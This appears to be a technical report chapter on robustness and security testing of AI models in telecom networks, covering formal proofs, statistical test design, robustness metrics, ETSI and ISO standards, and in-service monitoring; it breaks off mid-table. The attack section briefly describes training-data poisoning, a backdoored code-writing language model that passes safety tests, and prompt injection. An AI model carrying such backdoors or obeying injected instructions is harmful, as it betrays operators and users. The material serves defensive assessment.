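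The property that engineers most often try to prove is stability around one input. Let D(x) be the decision that the system makes on input x, and let x₀ be a recorded input. The system is stable around x₀ if

D(x) = D(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The left side of the inequality is the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the largest change considered. For a forecasting model, the property has to apply to the decision to switch off, because the forecast itself should change slightly when the inputs change.

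An invented forecaster with a single input shows how a proof works. The input x is the current load as a percentage of capacity, and the network has two units:

h₁ = max(0, x − 6)

h₂ = max(0, x − 4)

forecast = 14 + 2h₁ − h₂

The operator switches the carrier off when the forecast is below 20. At x = 10 the forecast is 16, so the carrier goes off. Could an error of up to 2 points in the load counter change that decision?

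Abstract interpretation, one of the methods in Part 2, answers this by working with the whole range from 8 to 12 instead of single values. On this range h₁ lies between 2 and 6 and h₂ between 4 and 8, so the forecast cannot exceed 14 + 12 − 4 = 22. Because 22 is above the threshold, the result is inconclusive. The forecast's true maximum is 18, because h₁ and h₂ rise together, but the calculation lets them vary separately. Cutting the range into four pieces, each one point wide, lowers the highest bound to 19 and completes the proof. If the switch-off threshold were 17, no proof would exist, because an input of 12 would be a counterexample, with a forecast of 18.

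No number of ordinary tests could provide the same guarantee, because the proof also covers all the points between those tested. But the amount of computation can grow quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of ten inputs into four pieces produces 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Better software avoids checking most of them. ISO considers formal methods applicable to all types of neural network but acknowledges that they can scale poorly. Formal methods are easiest to use on small networks and small ranges of input.

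A proof of stability around one input also doesn't guarantee stability around others. If the engineers prove that the model is stable around an input from a quiet Tuesday evening, they haven't shown that it will be stable during the festival. ISO calls stability around one input a local property, and a property that holds for all valid inputs a global one. Global properties are harder to specify, except where each input has a clear meaning, as in systems that prevent aircraft collisions.

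The load forecaster is such a case if its inputs include the number of attached phones. Engineers could try to prove that whenever a cell has more than 2,000 phones, the forecast stays above the switch-off threshold, whatever the other inputs. A proof would cover the festival without any festival data, which is probably the most valuable use of formal methods for such a model. The version without phone counts can't be checked this way, because none of its inputs distinguish the festival from any other Saturday. A similar property would also be hard to state for a beam-steering network that reads raw radio samples, since no single sample means anything by itself.

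The distance ε is also difficult to choose. Allowing every counter to vary by 2% is a reasonable model of measurement noise, but it does not cover a crowd that multiplies the number of phones by forty, or a broken sensor that reports zero. Engineers could enlarge ε to include both, but the range would then contain impossible inputs, such as thousands of active phones that generate no traffic, and inputs that call for a different decision, where a stable model would be wrong. ISO notes in Part 1 that neither stability nor robustness guarantees the other. For example, a forecaster that predicts 10% load every hour is stable, but its forecast would be wrong when a festival crowd raises the load.

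### Statistical tests in the draft of Part 3

Part 3, on statistical methods, would be the most useful of the three for a rating scheme, but it was still a draft at its last recorded stage, and the wording could change before publication. ISO/IEC dated the draft 8 December 2025, and BSI released an identical British edition of it, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), on 2 February. Serbia's standards institute records that voting on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 28 April 2026.

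The draft offers three main ways to decide whether a model is robust. Testers can measure how much performance drops from expected to unexpected conditions. They can apply a specific change to many inputs and count how often the model fails. Or they can estimate the probability that the model violates a stated property, even when violations are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. In each case, the model passes if the result is below a threshold.

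A failure that occurs once in a million cases will seldom appear in a few thousand random simulations, so testers need another way to estimate its probability. One technique that the draft cites, multi-level splitting, does this in stages. Testers first estimate how often a forecast comes moderately close to failure, then start from those cases and estimate how often they get closer still. If each of three stages has a probability of 1 in 100, the estimated probability of failure is their product, 1 in a million, and each stage may need only a few thousand runs. The estimate depends on the range of inputs that the testers chose to simulate.

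The kinds of test data that ISO/IEC distinguish also include the minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the record of an ordinary hour and a copy in which one counter reads zero. Testers can check whether the model's decision changes without knowing the load that followed, so they can make thousands of pairs from an operator's existing records.

Testers cannot simulate a festival by altering one counter, so they would compare a set of ordinary hours with a set of festival hours. The draft requires the condition under test to be the main difference between the two sets. Festivals tend to happen in summer and at rural sites. If testers compared them with a whole year of city traffic, they could not tell whether the crowd, the season or the location had caused a drop in the model's performance. Ordinary summer Saturdays at the same sites would be a better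 comparison.

Some of the draft's other provisions suit telecom networks well. It requires testers to examine changes separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, such as a crowd and a failed sensor at the same time. It also recommends retesting a model when it moves to different hardware, because lower numerical precision can change its outputs. A forecasting model that passed its tests on a supplier's server might behave differently on a small processor at a base station.

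The ISO/IEC methods leave the thresholds to testers, who must set and justify them before the assessment. This prevents a supplier from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. But one supplier may allow a drop of 5 points and another a drop of 20, and both could describe their forecasters as robust under the same standard. TEC could prevent this by fixing the thresholds along with the tests for an Indian rating.

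### Ways to score performance under shift

Testers can use results from ordinary and shifted conditions to compare models in several ways, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which model A's accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 when the conditions change, and model B's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. Model A loses less accuracy, but model B is still slightly more accurate under the changed conditions.

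The absolute score is the accuracy under shift, and B leads on it by 0.76 to 0.75. A leads on the retained share, the ratio considered earlier for a TEC rating, because it keeps 94% of its ordinary accuracy while B keeps only 84%.

Taori and colleagues argue that neither comparison isolates robustness, because a model that does better in ordinary conditions will usually do better in shifted ones too. They therefore ask whether a model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. Their measure, effective robustness, is

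ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f in ordinary and shifted conditions. The function β gives the typical accuracy under shift for models with the same acc₁ and no special robustness training. The researchers found β by fitting a trend line to the accuracies of many models without such training.

Suppose, as an invented trend, that ordinary models lose 10 points under this shift. The comparison then looks like this:

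| Measure | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy, acc₁ | 0.80 | 0.90 | B |
| Absolute score under shift, acc₂ | 0.75 | 0.76 | B |
| Retained share, acc₂ / acc₁ | 0.94 | 0.84 | A |
| Expected score, β(acc₁), invented | 0.70 | 0.80 | |
| Effective robustness, ρ | +0.05 | −0.04 | A |

Model A scores 5 points above expectation and model B scores 4 points below it. A different β would change these values, but B would rank above A only if ordinary models gained less than 1 point under shift for 10 extra points of ordinary accuracy.

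An operator should nevertheless buy B, which is better in ordinary conditions and no worse at the festival. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out whether a supplier's method works. If A's designers did something unusual, applying it to B might produce a model better than either. Taori and colleagues recognise this limit and add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in acc₂ when engineers apply a robustness method to a given model. Models can score well on one measure and badly on the other. On a test of small changes between video frames, models trained to withstand tiny alterations to pixels had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so the training had made them less accurate under shift.

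The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the 204 image classifiers they covered, in 213 test conditions, are several generations old. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often carried over poorly to natural changes between datasets. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, though not every model trained on more data improved. The same figures may not hold for load forecasters, but the result is a good reason not to substitute a noise test for a festival test.

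Calculating β for telecom models would require many models to compare. Taori and colleagues fitted their trend line to 78 ordinary models, all tested on the same data. For load forecasting, a laboratory would have to train or collect a similar group and run every model on the same ordinary and festival hours. If a market had only three or four suppliers, their products alone could not establish a trend.

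All of these scores are averages, so they can hide poor performance in part of the network. Suppose a forecaster makes the right decision 95% of the time at 950 sites and 60% of the time at 50 sites near stadiums and festival grounds. Its average is 93%, but its worst-subgroup score is 60%, which is the figure that matters to people at those 50 sites. However, testers have to choose the subgroups in advance and will miss a weakness that is spread across them.

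### Quality and stability in ControlledShifts

More recently, *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict the movements of road users for self-driving cars. It scored quality, meaning how much better a model is than a simple one, separately from stability, meaning how well the model maintains its own performance under shift. The retained share does not separate the two. A poor model can be very stable because it has little performance to lose.

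The researchers created the shifts by dividing existing data in new ways. From about 45,000 recorded driving scenarios, one benchmark held out the 15% with the largest number of irrelevant road users, and another held out the 15% with the greatest safety relevance. A third held out scenarios with unusual road layouts. The researchers trained each model on the remaining scenarios and tested it on the held-out ones. An operator could do the same by holding out the 15% of cell-hours with the largest number of attached phones.

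Both scores use ratios of errors. For each error metric,

ratio = error of the reference model / error of the tested model

so a value above 1 means that the tested model does better than the reference. On each benchmark,

score = average over the metrics of √(ratio on familiar data × ratio on held-out data)

For quality, the reference is a small model that sees neither the map nor other road users. For stability, it is the same design trained and tested on a random division of the data, without a deliberate shift. The overall score is the average over the three benchmarks. Averaging the published benchmark scores gives these results:

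| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple reference model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Navarro and colleagues observe that the quality and stability rankings are nearly opposite. The simple model ranks last in quality and first in stability, while AutoBot ranks second in quality and last in stability. This supports their decision to publish two numbers.

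But this pattern depends heavily on the road-layout benchmark. The simple model scored 1.19 for stability there because its errors on both the familiar and the held-out roads were smaller than under the random division. The held-out layouts were mostly long, straight roads. Without that benchmark, the simple model falls from first to fourth in stability, and Wayformer and MTR take the top two places on both scores. A model can therefore get a higher stability score because the data is easier. A telecom version would have the same problem if the held-out sites carried more predictable traffic.

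The quality score also hides a failure that matters for safety. On the safety benchmark, Wayformer's errors in predicting where road users would end up were about a fifth of the simple model's, a ratio of 5.0. But its predicted paths came too close to other road users more often than the simple model's did, a ratio of 0.87. Its quality score, the average over all five metrics, was still 3.26, the highest on that benchmark. A load forecaster could likewise have very low average errors yet underestimate crowds more often than a simple rule.

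Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark, so small score differences may reflect chance in training. They also say that choosing the reference model is still an open problem, since every quality score depends on it. One candidate for a telecom rating is a model that predicts the next hour's load will equal the load at the same hour last week. Any laboratory could reproduce this model.

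The method also requires testers to retrain the model without the held-out cases. A supplier can do that, but an outside laboratory with only the finished product cannot. The laboratory may not know whether last year's festivals were in the training data, so it would need data recorded after the supplier finished training.

### Worst-case loss over plausible shifts

Testers can search the data for the mix of conditions in which a model would do worst, rather than choosing subgroups in advance. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) presents a method for this that uses a single test dataset.

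The tester first decides what may change and what must stay fixed. For the forecaster, the number of phones could change while the mix of sites and hours stays the same. The tester then chooses a share s of the data, and the method finds the part of that size on which the model has the highest average loss. With W for the variables that may change and Z for the fixed ones, the worst-case loss is

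R(s) = max over h of (1/s) × E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)], with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s

Here μ is the expected loss for cases with given values of W and Z, and h, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of those cases included in the worst part. The condition on the right makes the method take the same share from every kind of site and hour. Without it, the search might pick only the stadium sites instead of the worst cases for each kind of site and hour.

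The share s also defines which shifts count as plausible. With s = 0.2, the method covers every shift in which, for a given site and hour, no condition becomes more than five times as common as in the data. Suppose a type of site has light traffic in 70% of hours, busy traffic in 20% and crowds in 10%, and the forecaster makes the wrong decision in 1%, 4% and 20% of those hours respectively. The forecaster's average error rate is 3.5%. The worst fifth of the data consists of all the crowded hours and half of the busy ones, which gives an error rate of 12%. The worst tenth consists only of crowded hours, so the error rate is 20%.

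Real data have many variables, so testers cannot read μ from a small table. Subbaswamy and colleagues train one statistical model to predict the loss and another to find the cut-off for the worst share. They split the data into parts and make predictions for each part with models trained on the others. They then apply a correction, based on the actual losses, that reduces the bias from errors in those models and lets testers calculate a margin of error.

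The researchers checked the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and for 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. Using only data from the first hospital, the researchers estimated the model's worst-case accuracy under a shift of that size. Its actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate and well within the 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between two hospitals in the same network.

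The method cannot estimate performance in conditions that the data do not contain. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events happen that never occur in an emergency department. If an operator's records include a few small festivals, the method can estimate what would happen if such festivals became more common. If the records include none, the worst case it reports will leave festivals out and look reassuring as a result. Estimating performance on a small share of the data also takes a lot of data, because the worst 1% of 10,000 cell-hours is only 100 cell-hours.

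### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a supplier tests its forecaster in n festival hours and it never switches off a carrier that people need. As with years of service without an incident, this does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

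(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claim that the forecaster fails in fewer than 0.1% of festival hours therefore takes about 3,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, it takes about 4,700.

Comparing two models can take even more test cases. In the example from Taori and colleagues, the models scored 0.75 and 0.76 under shift. If a laboratory tested each model on a separate set of independent cases, it would need about 14,000 cases per model to distinguish a 0.01 difference from chance at the usual 95% level. Testing both on the same cases would reduce the number. A rating with finely spaced grades could easily show differences that the tests cannot support.

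Network data make the problem worse because the tests are rarely independent. Three hundred cell-hours from one festival share the same crowd, weather and programme, so if the forecaster copes with one of them it will probably cope with the others. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for this. If each festival supplies m cell-hours and the correlation between them is r, then n cell-hours are worth about

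n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent tests. Suppose a supplier collects 3,000 cell-hours from ten festivals, with 300 from each, and the correlation is 0.1 (an invented value). These are worth about 97 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, instead of the 0.1% that the raw count suggests.

Recording more cells at the same festivals would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1, one festival provides the equivalent of at most ten independent tests, however many cells the supplier records. Supporting a claim of under 0.1% would therefore take at least 300 festivals, more than Portugal held in 2017. A single supplier is unlikely to have records from that many, but several operators could pool theirs.

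Simulation can easily supply thousands of independent crowds. The bound then applies to the simulated crowds, and it holds for real ones only to the extent that the simulator reproduces how people move and use their phones. A laboratory could check this by running the forecaster on simulated versions of festivals it has records of and comparing the errors with those on the real data. Ten real festivals are far too few to prove a failure rate of 0.1%, but they may be enough to show that a simulator is badly inaccurate.

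## Testing and protecting integrity against attack

Suppose a supplier runs 3,000 independent tests on records of past festivals, and its forecaster never switches off a carrier that people need. That would support a claimed failure rate of under 0.1%, but only for festivals like those in the records. The rate does not apply to attacks, because an attacker does not choose an hour at random. If the forecaster fails on one rare pattern of attached phones, an attacker who can find and reproduce that pattern can make it fail at will.

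Average performance and performance under attack are therefore different quantities. Let L(x, y) be 1 if the forecaster makes the wrong decision on input x when the load turns out to be y, and 0 if it makes the right one. Let S(x) be the set of inputs that an attacker could substitute for x, including x itself. Then

average error rate = E[L(x, y)]

error rate under attack = E[max over x′ in S(x) of L(x′, y)]

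Suppose forecaster A is wrong in 1% of hours, and an attacker could make it wrong in another 30%. Forecaster B is wrong in 2% of hours, and an attacker could make it wrong in another 3%. A does better in an ordinary test, but under attack A is wrong in 31% of hours and B in 5%. If the attacker alters the model itself, neither figure applies, because the testers measured a different model from the one now making the decisions.

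### How attacks could reach a telecom system

The main survey of attacks on AI in telecom is ETSI's technical report TR 104 051, *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025). Its categories come from NIST: poisoned training data, manipulated inputs (which NIST calls evasion), supply chain attacks, theft of private data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

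Attackers can corrupt a model by poisoning its training data. ETSI (2025) describes work by Nguyen and colleagues, who added certain patterns of malicious activity to a training set and labelled them as harmless. The resulting models did their intended job well but consistently ignored those patterns. In a telecom network, an anomaly detector trained this way might catch most intrusions but miss the one the attacker was planning.

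An attacker can manipulate a model's inputs without changing the model itself. For example, an AI system may use a series of measurements to decide when to hand a moving phone over from one cell to another. Small distortions in that series could make the system select worse cells, degrading service in an area the attacker chooses.

Alteration of the model file is a particular risk when the model runs on customers' phones, because the network has to send it there. ETSI compares two routes. The control plane, which carries the network's own signalling, protects the file against alteration, but a large model could crowd out the signalling. The user plane, which carries customers' data, can handle large models, but the operator may have no control over what arrives. If somebody replaced a handover model in transit, customers would still blame the operator for their dropped calls. ETSI also describes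 a hybrid, in which the control plane sets up the cryptographic protection and the user plane carries the file.

A compromised supplier can cause harm before the operator receives anything. Suppose an operator buys a language model to write the configuration code for new sites. If somebody has poisoned the model, it could write code that works but contains a hidden weakness. ETSI warns that such models can appear to pass safety tests. For example, if the flaw appears on only one in a million of the inputs that testers draw, 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of triggering it.

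The report's terms differ from those used here. Following NIST, it counts manipulated inputs as an "integrity violation" even when nobody has altered the data, the model or the software.

TR 104 051 is a good checklist of plausible attacks, but it does not show how often they would succeed, and it contains no measurements from a telecom network. The two attack papers in its reference list are about time series and log analysis, and the list does not include the work by Nguyen and colleagues.

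### Identifying vulnerabilities step by step

Engineers can use such a checklist to assess one system in five steps: list the assets, describe the attacker, choose the tests, measure the results and record the remaining risk. EN 304 223, a European standard that ETSI adopted in December 2025, has provisions on most of these steps.

The standard requires an inventory of assets and the connections between them. For the festival forecaster, the inventory would include the model file, the training data, the load counters, the server that delivers updates and the rule that switches a carrier off below 20% of capacity. The rule is easy to forget because it isn't AI. But if an attacker changed 20% to 95%, the carrier would switch off during the festival even though the forecast of 90% was correct.

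One weak component can cause errors in the components connected to it. ETSI gives the example of a service-assurance system in which separate components diagnose a problem, plan a repair and carry it out. If an attacker causes a wrong diagnosis, even a sound repair planner will plan the wrong repair. ETSI treats the possible attacks on the whole system as the union of the attacks on its components.

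The description of the attacker should state what the attacker knows and can change. Someone with a copy of the model can search it for weaknesses offline, while someone without one has to learn from its responses. For the forecaster, testers might assume an attacker who has no copy, controls up to 300 phones in one cell and cannot write to the counters. Test results mean little without this description, because a supplier that allowed its testers 10 phones would report far better results than one that allowed 300, even for the same model.

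The choice of tests depends on the assets being protected and the expected attacker. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) includes adversarial attacks, metamorphic testing and differential testing among its methods. Adversarial attacks search for inputs that cause errors. Metamorphic testing checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should. For example, adding active phones to a cell should not lower the forecast load. Differential testing compares the outputs of two systems given the same inputs. Testers could run the approved model and the model in service on the same 1,000 records and investigate any difference. TR 104 051 suggests that operators may need a separate test bed for evaluating new models, since telecom systems are critical infrastructure.

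The last step is to record what the tests did not resolve. Under EN 304 223, developers must tell operators about threats they cannot remove, and operators must pass this information on to users. A useful record for the forecaster would list the model version, the assumed attacker, the results and any untested conditions, such as an attacker with more than 300 phones. It should also name the person who accepted the risk, so that somebody has to reconsider it when the model or the network changes.

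### Measuring resistance to attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate:

success rate = correct decisions that the attack made wrong / decisions that were correct before the attack

Suppose a forecaster makes 940 correct decisions out of 1,000, and an attack makes 188 of them wrong. The attack's success rate is 188 out of 940, or 20%. Another common measure, the share of all inputs misclassified under attack, also counts the 60 decisions that were already wrong, which gives 24.8%. Buyers need to know which measure a supplier is quoting. If a forecaster makes only 500 correct decisions out of 1,000 and the attack makes 50 of those wrong, the attack's success rate is 10%, but the forecaster is wrong on 55% of inputs.

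Both figures depend on the skill of the testers. If their attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same powers could achieve. The formal proofs in the ISO/IEC 24029 series can provide an upper bound. Suppose an attack changes 12% of the correct decisions, and a proof shows that 70% of them would withstand any attack within the same limits. The true figure then lies between 12% and 30%. Better attacks and proofs would narrow that range.

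Poisoning may not reduce accuracy on ordinary data, so it needs a different measurement. Testers can plant a harmless pattern in a copy of the training data, train a model on it, and record how often the pattern causes the intended error and whether the developer's checks find the pattern. This tests how well the developer's process catches poisoning, but not whether the real training data is clean.

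Defences also add response time, which is the system's response time with the defence minus its response time without it. An average can hide rare but long delays. For example, an input check that takes 5 milliseconds in 99% of cases and 400 milliseconds in the rest adds about 9 milliseconds on average. In a beam-steering system that must answer within 20 milliseconds, this check would make one decision in a hundred arrive far too late, even though the average looks acceptable. Neither delay matters for a forecaster that works an hour ahead.

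### Matching mitigations to threats

Each mitigation deals with part of the problem:

| Threat | Main mitigations | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Provenance records | Poisoning that nobody has discovered |
| Manipulated inputs | Input checks, adversarial training | Inputs that look normal, or attacks unlike those in training |
| Altered model file | Signed models | Flaws already present when the developer signed the file |
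| Compromised supplier | Isolation, fresh tests by the operator | Harm that the model can do within its permissions |

Provenance records show where data came from and when. EN 304 223 requires developers to document how they obtained any public training data, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. The records limit the damage from poisoning but do not prevent it. Suppose an operator learns in May that an intruder had access to the counters at 40 sites for two weeks in March. Good records would let it remove only the data from those sites and weeks and retrain the forecaster, rather than having to distrust the whole dataset.

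To protect model files, the standard requires developers to publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. But if the hash arrives with the file, an attacker who replaces one can replace both. A digital signature is stronger because creating a valid one requires the developer's secret key. The equipment should check the signature every time it loads the model, because somebody could alter the file after delivery. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) covers the integrity of both the model and the data the machine uses to start up. It also provides for a bill of materials for each model, listing what went into it.

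Input checks flag data that seems wrong, such as readings that show thousands of active phones but no traffic. They can produce many false alarms. A network with 10,000 cells and hourly forecasts has 240,000 inputs a day. If a check wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff receive about 1,200 false alarms a day. If an attacker manipulates 50 inputs that day and the check catches 45, fewer than 4% of the alarms are real.

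A strict check can also make the model less robust to natural shifts. If the check discards unusual inputs, it would throw away an accurate phone count from a festival when that count is needed for the forecast. Comparing the count with an independent measurement, such as traffic volume, is safer than rejecting it because it is high.

Adversarial training is the mitigation that TR 104 051 recommends most directly for manipulated inputs. For each training example, the developer searches for the permitted change that causes the largest error, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. With θ for the model's parameters and the loss now measuring the size of the error, the aim is to

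minimise over θ: E[max over x′ in S(x) of L_θ(x′, y)]

This is the earlier formula for performance under attack, except that the developer now adjusts the model to reduce its value. The search makes training slower, but the finished model takes no longer to run. The protection is weaker against changes outside S(x), so a forecaster trained to withstand 300 false phones may still fail against 500.

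ETSI gives no figures for how much adversarial training helps or harms models in a telecom network. The image classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested lost accuracy on natural changes between video frames after such training. Radio and traffic models might also lose accuracy, but the image results can't be used to estimate how much. An operator would need to measure both the benefit and the harm on its own model.

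It could then work out when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose adversarial training lowers a forecaster's share of correct decisions in ordinary hours from 98% to 96% and raises it under attack from 40% to 80%. (These numbers are invented.) If q is the share of hours under attack and all errors cost the same, the training pays off when

0.40 × q > 0.02 × (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed about 4.8%. Few operators will face attacks that often. But an attacker will choose the hours when an error does most harm. If each error under attack costs 50 times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 0.1%, or about nine hours a year. The case for adversarial training therefore depends heavily on the application, and for a model that can only waste electricity it may be weak.

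ETSI also suggests ensembling, in which several models make the decision together. If an attack has an independent 20% chance of fooling each of three models, it has a 10.4% chance of fooling a majority. Models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

Isolation limits the harm if other defences fail. EN 304 223 requires developers to separate development environments from the rest of their systems and to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. The festival forecaster needs permission to switch off the extra carriers, but not the basic layer of coverage. If the network enforces that limit outside the model, even a fully compromised forecaster cannot leave the field without signal.

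### The structure of EN 304 223

The standard grew out of DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), which the UK's technology department published in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and into a European standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It applies to AI in every sector and arranges 13 principles in five phases:

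| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1–4: awareness of threats, security in the design, risk management, human responsibility |
| Development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing |
| Deployment | 10: communication with users |
| Maintenance | 11–12: security updates, monitoring |
| End of life | 13: disposal of data and models |

Each principle contains several detailed provisions. The earlier specification had 72 items for organisations to track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. Most principles also name the parties mainly responsible, such as developers, operators and data custodians. Naming them is useful in telecoms, where a supplier may train the forecaster while the operator owns the counters and runs the model. Each could otherwise assume the other was protecting the data.

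The wording separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Operators must test a system before deploying it and must repeat evaluations of released models they intend to use, but using independent security testers is only a recommendation. An operator could therefore comply by having the supplier's own staff help with the tests, which leaves the conflict of interest found in self-certified ratings.

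A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess whether a system conforms. It was still in development in early 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without it, assessors have to decide for themselves on matters such as what counts as an adequate threat analysis, and two of them may disagree about the same forecaster. ETSI (2026) describes a separate specification, TS 104 008, as a method for automated, continuing checks on AI that developers update and retrain, for which a single audit is not enough. This method would suit a forecaster that its supplier retrains every month, provided assessors first agree what to check for.

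### Work at the ITU

ITU-T is preparing a document closer to a measurement standard, *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* (2026), known as X.seg-AI. It would set out indicators and evaluation methods for the data, the model and the environment in which the model runs. According to the project's summary, the work is needed because there is no unified standard for evaluating AI security. The plan includes evaluating the "levels" of particular kinds of security, so the results might eventually feed into a rating. China Mobile, Alibaba and the Chinese research institute CAICT support the project, which ITU registered in April 2026 and expects to finish in the first quarter of 2028.

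India has proposed ITU work on the narrower question of whether a model is what its supplier claims. The Department of Telecommunications (India), in *Proposal of new work item on ITU-T X.SG-AMV* (2026), suggested security guidelines for AI model verification that would cover "Provenance, Integrity and Validation". The department submitted the proposal on 25 August for a study group meeting on 7 September, and only registered ITU users can read the text. The proposal gives suppliers nothing to comply with yet. If the project started in September and took as long as X.seg-AI, it would finish around the middle of 2028. Guidelines of this kind could complement TEC's robustness rating, because the rating is of little use to an operator that cannot confirm it received the model TEC's assessors tested.

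### Whether controls can stand in for measurements

Compliance with EN 304 223 does not show how robust a supplier's model is, because the standard sets no pass mark. It requires designs that withstand attacks and unexpected inputs, but it does not state how strong the attacks should be or how many failures are acceptable. It also lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk. Two suppliers that keep inventories, analyse threats, publish hashes and test their forecasting models could both comply, even if the same attack succeeds 5% of the time against one model and 60% against the other.

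Hall, who works for the UK department that wrote the original code, describes the requirements as "clear, testable" in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. That description fits provisions that an assessor can check with a yes or no, such as whether a developer publishes hashes, but it fits the duty to withstand attacks much less well.

Defenders of controls can reply that no test set contains every attack. A forecasting model that reads 20 counters, each with 100 possible values, has 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. A properly enforced signature check rejects any altered model file, even if no tester has thought of that alteration. Isolation limits what a compromised model can do, however the attacker compromised it.

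This reply is convincing for altered files, but not for inputs that arrive by a legitimate route. If an attacker brings real phones into the field, every signature is still valid and none of these controls would stop the attack. The operator therefore needs to know how the forecaster behaves during such an attack, and a measured success rate for a stated attacker is more useful here than a certificate of compliance. According to the standard, AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after organisations apply controls.

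Controls also need testing, because a signature check protects nothing if an engineer has switched it off for maintenance. Suppose 100 of an operator's 10,000 base stations do not check signatures, and an attacker needs only one of them. If testers try to load an altered file at 30 stations chosen at random, there is a 74% chance that all 30 will reject it. A complete inventory that records whether the check is active at each station would find all 100 unprotected stations.

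## Monitoring models in service and falling back when they fail

A signature check can confirm that a base station runs the approved model, but that model may still perform poorly at that site. More testing in advance cannot rule this out. 3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a draft of the partnership's technical report on AI for the radio link between phones and base stations, gives examples of conditions that testers might vary. They include urban cells with antennas above or below the rooftops, each with five mixes of indoor and outdoor users, as well as indoor cells. Carrier frequency, bandwidth and the number of antenna ports can each take two values. These examples combine into 88 settings. A supplier would need 7,656 tests to find out how a model trained in each setting performs in every other, and none of them would cover changes at a particular site, such as a new glass office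 block opposite the mast.

The alternative is to monitor the model in service and keep a fallback ready. However, according to a contribution to 3GPP's group on performance requirements, some options for testing after deployment would be a large burden. Operators can reduce that burden by checking samples of the model's ordinary work instead of repeating formal tests, although the checks still use some radio capacity.

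### How a phone reports its radio channel

The best-documented example is feedback of channel state information (CSI), which describes how a signal changes on its way from each of a base station's antennas to a phone, including reflections off walls and cars. A base station with many antennas can concentrate its signal on one phone by sending a slightly different version from each antenna, so that the versions reinforce each other where the phone is. It needs CSI to choose those versions. Many networks send and receive on different frequencies, so the base station cannot measure the outgoing channel itself, and the phone measures it and reports back.

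A full-precision report can take up to about 150,000 bits, according to 3GPP. Phones typically report every 40 to 160 milliseconds (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2026, *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*). At the shortest interval, full reports would use up to about 3.75 megabits per second of each phone's upload capacity, so phones compress them. In the conventional method, the phone picks the closest match from a codebook, a list of standard patterns that the base station also holds. In the AI method, a neural network on the phone (the encoder) turns the measurement into a message of perhaps 1,000 bits or fewer, and a second network at the base station (the decoder) reconstructs the measurement.

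The usual measure of quality is the squared generalised cosine similarity, or SGCS. Let w be the ideal set of antenna weights and w̃ the set that the base station reconstructs. Then

SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² × ‖w‖²)

For real numbers, w̃ᴴw is the ordinary dot product. With two antennas, if the ideal weights are (1, 1) and the reconstructed ones are (1, 0.5), the SGCS is 1.5² / (1.25 × 2) = 0.9, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A phone with one receiving antenna would therefore receive 90% of the signal power that a perfect report would have produced.

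### Three tests of generalisation

3GPP defines three ways to test whether a model copes with a change of setting. In Case 1, engineers train and test the model in the same setting. In Case 2, they train it in one setting and test it in another. In Case 3, they train it on a mixture of settings and test it in one of them. The benchmark for Cases 2 and 3 is a specialist, a model trained only for the test setting.

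Equipment makers and other companies ran these tests in their own simulators and submitted the results. For CSI compression, the losses in SGCS relative to the specialist were as follows:

| Change of setting | Case 2: trained elsewhere | Case 3: trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|
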